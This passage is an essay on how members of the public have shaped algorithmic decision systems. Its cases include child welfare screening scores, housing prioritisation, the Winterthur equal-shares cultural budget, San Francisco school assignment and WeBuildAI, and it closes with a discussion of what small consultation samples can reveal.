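Workshops have raised more basic objections. In 2019 Anna Brown and colleagues reported on sessions with 83 people, including families, agency staff and service providers. The participants' discomfort with algorithms came largely from distrust of the child welfare system itself. Logan Stapleton and colleagues then asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. For their 2022 study, they held seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that the models would repeat or worsen existing problems. They suggested using data to support families instead, and proposed changes that needed little or no technology. These answers could not have come from a survey about which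 facts should raise a family's score.

In 2022 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that the tool's score on its own would have flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. County officials defended the tool, calling the analysis hypothetical and saying that staff could always override the score. Overrides can correct individual mistakes, but they do not address a parent's objection that a report about a struggling family should lead to help instead of an investigation.

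The county still has a reasonable case for using a score. With or without one, hotline staff have to decide which reports to investigate, and their unaided judgement may be biased too. More support for families might reduce the number of reports, but somebody would have to screen the rest. The workshops are therefore better evidence about what the county should do besides screening than about whether a score makes screening worse.

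In 2023 Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues reported on a system that an American county was already using to decide which homeless people should get scarce housing first. Their 21 participants were county workers, service providers and people with experience of homelessness. The researchers showed them unfinished comic strips about different stages of the system's design, and asked them to respond and fill in the gaps. People with no knowledge of AI gave specific criticisms of the objective, the model, the data and the way staff used the results. Such criticisms can be important because, for instance, a model that estimates need from hospital records will underestimate the needs of a sick person who avoids hospitals.

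The result weakens a common excuse for limited consultation, that the public cannot understand the technical choices. All 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants help shape the user interface, but few asked them about the model. However, Kuo's participants could only make suggestions, which the county was free to ignore.

### A budget that residents divided themselves

Each year, a foundation in Winterthur, Switzerland, invites residents chosen by lot to distribute about 400,000 Swiss francs among local cultural projects. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes the 2025 round. Of 250 residents invited, 42 agreed to take part and 38 stayed, receiving 500 francs each for their time. The money came from the foundation's endowment, but a city dividing a public budget would face much the same problem.

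In 2024, the committee allocated half the money by members' votes and the other half through group discussion. Several members were unsure whether to support projects they personally liked or projects that would be good for the city, so for 2025 the researchers and organisers gave every member both roles.

The committee first agreed on eight aims, such as helping newcomers to the cultural scene and reaching many people. Members then divided points among the aims to set their weights, which ranged from 19% for curiosity and learning to 6% for tradition and history. They also said what share of the budget the groups should control. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged 49.5%, so the organisers split the budget equally between individuals and groups.

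On the decision day, 36 members worked in small groups, each judging projects by a single aim. In the afternoon, every member divided 20 points among at least three projects. A fixed accounting algorithm, with no machine learning, then combined the results. It gave each person and each aim a virtual budget, and funded a project only if its supporters could pay for it together.

Suppose a committee has 1,200 francs, three members and two aims. Half the money goes to the members, 200 francs each. The rest goes to the aims, 360 francs for inclusion and 240 for heritage. Two members and the inclusion group support both a 570-franc play and a 600-franc dance festival. The third member and the heritage group support a 440-franc history walk.

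The play's supporters have 760 francs between them. Paying for the play would leave them with 190, so they could not afford the festival. The third member and the heritage group have exactly enough for the walk. A simple vote count would instead fund the play and the festival, since each has more supporters than the walk, and the remaining 30 francs would not cover the walk. With purses, a majority cannot spend the minority's share.

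In Winterthur, the method funded 43 of 121 proposals for 378,901 francs. Funding projects in order of points until the money ran out would have covered 35 using only the individual votes, or 33 using only the group points. Yang and Scheurer also used members' earlier assessments to score how well each set of projects matched the committee's aims. The funded set scored 86, compared with 71 and 68.5 for the alternatives. Each set averaged about 2 points per project, so the funded set scored higher because it included more projects, not because its projects matched the aims better.

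The two roles were not fully separate, because members saw the groups' results before casting their own votes. They were much more likely to give points to projects with broad support from other groups. But they also held back points when the groups had backed a project more strongly than its earlier ratings suggested, and one member reported ruling out projects that already had very high group scores. Their individual votes were therefore partly tactical, and Yang and Scheurer suggest hiding group results where independent opinions matter more.

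Of the 32 members who answered a survey afterwards, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to take part. Each member could see a "voting receipt" showing which projects their share had paid for, but several did not understand how the system chose projects, and one felt that individual voices had been somewhat lost. Others trusted the algorithm without understanding it, which is useful to the organisers but does not show that the explanations worked. The researchers were assessing their own project, since one had helped to design the process and the other worked for the foundation.

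### When participation changes the design

Critics of participatory projects argue that officials often consult people after the main decisions and use the consultation to make those decisions look legitimate. Delgado and colleagues found some support for this when they interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Participants in the projects could often discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it should. One interviewee admitted that the team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those it most wanted to help. Another defended sessions of only two hours as better than nothing.

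The 80 published projects fit these accounts. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of them. Of the 68 that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. A single session can still be worthwhile if it reveals a missing goal early enough for designers to act on it. If the designers have already settled the objective, the session may mainly let them claim public support.

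San Francisco's choice of neighbourhood schools partly fits the criticism. Before the October vote, the district surveyed nearly 3,000 people about two options that would both guarantee a place near home. The first also let families apply to any other school with free places, and Maxwell reports that 72% said it would meet their needs. The second limited further applications to specialised options such as language programmes and K–8 schools, and only 48% said it would meet their needs. The board chose the second. The district says it is changing the system because families found it complicated and unpredictable, but that complaint is no reason to prefer the less popular option.

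The board's supporters argued that open choice benefits families with time to research schools, while schools in poorer neighbourhoods lose pupils and resources. Superintendent Maria Su said the local school should be "a good option and a certain one", according to KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026). An elected board can reasonably overrule a survey for such reasons, especially if the respondents are unlikely to represent the families with the worst schools.

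But the decision could also leave those families worse off. In 2017 about three quarters of the children with priority enrolled outside the low-scoring areas where they lived, and the new policy would prevent many such children from doing so. At workshops in the Bayview neighbourhood in 2020, families told the district that assignment rules would matter far less if every school were good. The district now plans to meet families about the details of the new policy. The investment plan the board will consider in April 2027 will be better evidence of the families' influence than the number of meetings.

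Participation has had more effect elsewhere. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to remove age from its welfare model, but not to abandon the model. The Winterthur committee's difficulties in 2024 led to a new procedure, and its members set the weights for the next one. Only the Winterthur organisers had agreed beforehand to let participants' answers determine the result.

An earlier project, WeBuildAI, also put participants' views directly into an algorithm. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own priorities, partly by answering pairwise comparisons. Each model's preferences then counted as a vote on where each donation should go. The researchers reported fairer outcomes, and the exercise revealed inconsistencies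 in the charity's decisions. But the charity depended on its participants' goodwill, so it had more reason to share control than a welfare office would.

Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, object to relying on votes at all when people disagree deeply. They suggest that members of the public could write a policy proposal together, and that researchers could compare their opinions before and after. If people disagree over a tool that predicts reoffending, for instance, officials may care most about accuracy and defendants about false alarms. A majority vote would settle the matter without either side having to understand the other. The proposal is plausible, but the paper is a position paper and had no participants. In Winterthur, 15 of the 32 survey respondents described some change in how they saw culture or the city, which suggests that discussion can broaden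 people's views, though most of them had volunteered to discuss culture.

### How much a small group can reveal

If one family in ten has a difficulty, a random sample of 13 parents will include at least one from such a family about 75% of the time, and a sample of 35 will do so about 97% of the time. A few dozen interviews can therefore uncover most common problems, provided people are willing to mention them. But if four of the 13 parents mention transport, the true share of families with that problem could be from about 9% to 61%.

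Those figures assume random selection, which none of these studies achieved. Robertson and colleagues recruited parents through email and Facebook groups and interviewed them in English. They heard few new themes after about ten interviews, but this applies only to the sort of parent who joined those groups. A hundred more such interviews might still have revealed little about families with no car or little English. Even Winterthur used its lottery only to decide whom to invite. About one in six accepted, and 62% of the committee had higher education.

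An agency that hears of a new problem in a workshop could run a larger survey to check how common it is, and pay interviewers to reach people who would not answer online. If the harm is serious, the agency may not need to wait for the results. For example, one parent who cannot get a disabled child up a hill is enough reason to check whether the assignment rules account for such cases.
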